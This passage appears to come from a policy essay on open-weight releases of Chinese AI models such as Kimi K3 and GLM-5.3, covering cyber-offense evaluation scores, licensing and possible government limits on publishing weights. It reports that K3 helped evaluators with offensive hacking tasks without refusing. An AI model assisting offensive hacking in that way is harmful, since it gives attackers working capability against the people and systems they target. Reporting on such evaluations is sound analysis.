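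Moonshot showed less restraint with Kimi K3, releasing the weights eleven days after launch. The Decoder reports that K3 helped American and British evaluators with offensive hacking tasks without refusing. However, K3 was less dangerous than GLM-5.3. In CAISI's tests, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

Some Chinese companies now use tighter licences, which protect revenue but do not stop attackers, who can ignore them. Not every company has adopted such licences. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, as R1 is, though accounts of GLM-5.3's terms differ.

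Government limits would matter much more. In a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, two committee chairmen write that Beijing "has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models". This is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and comes from politicians who want Americans to stop depending on Chinese AI. The chairmen also cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which is evidence against such restrictions.

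If Beijing stopped companies from publishing their best models, the gap between open and closed models would probably widen, and withholding an American model would give defenders more time. American developers would also lose less influence by holding back, because they would no longer face their strongest open competitors. A developer that had already published a frontier model on the grounds that China was about to match it could not undo the release.
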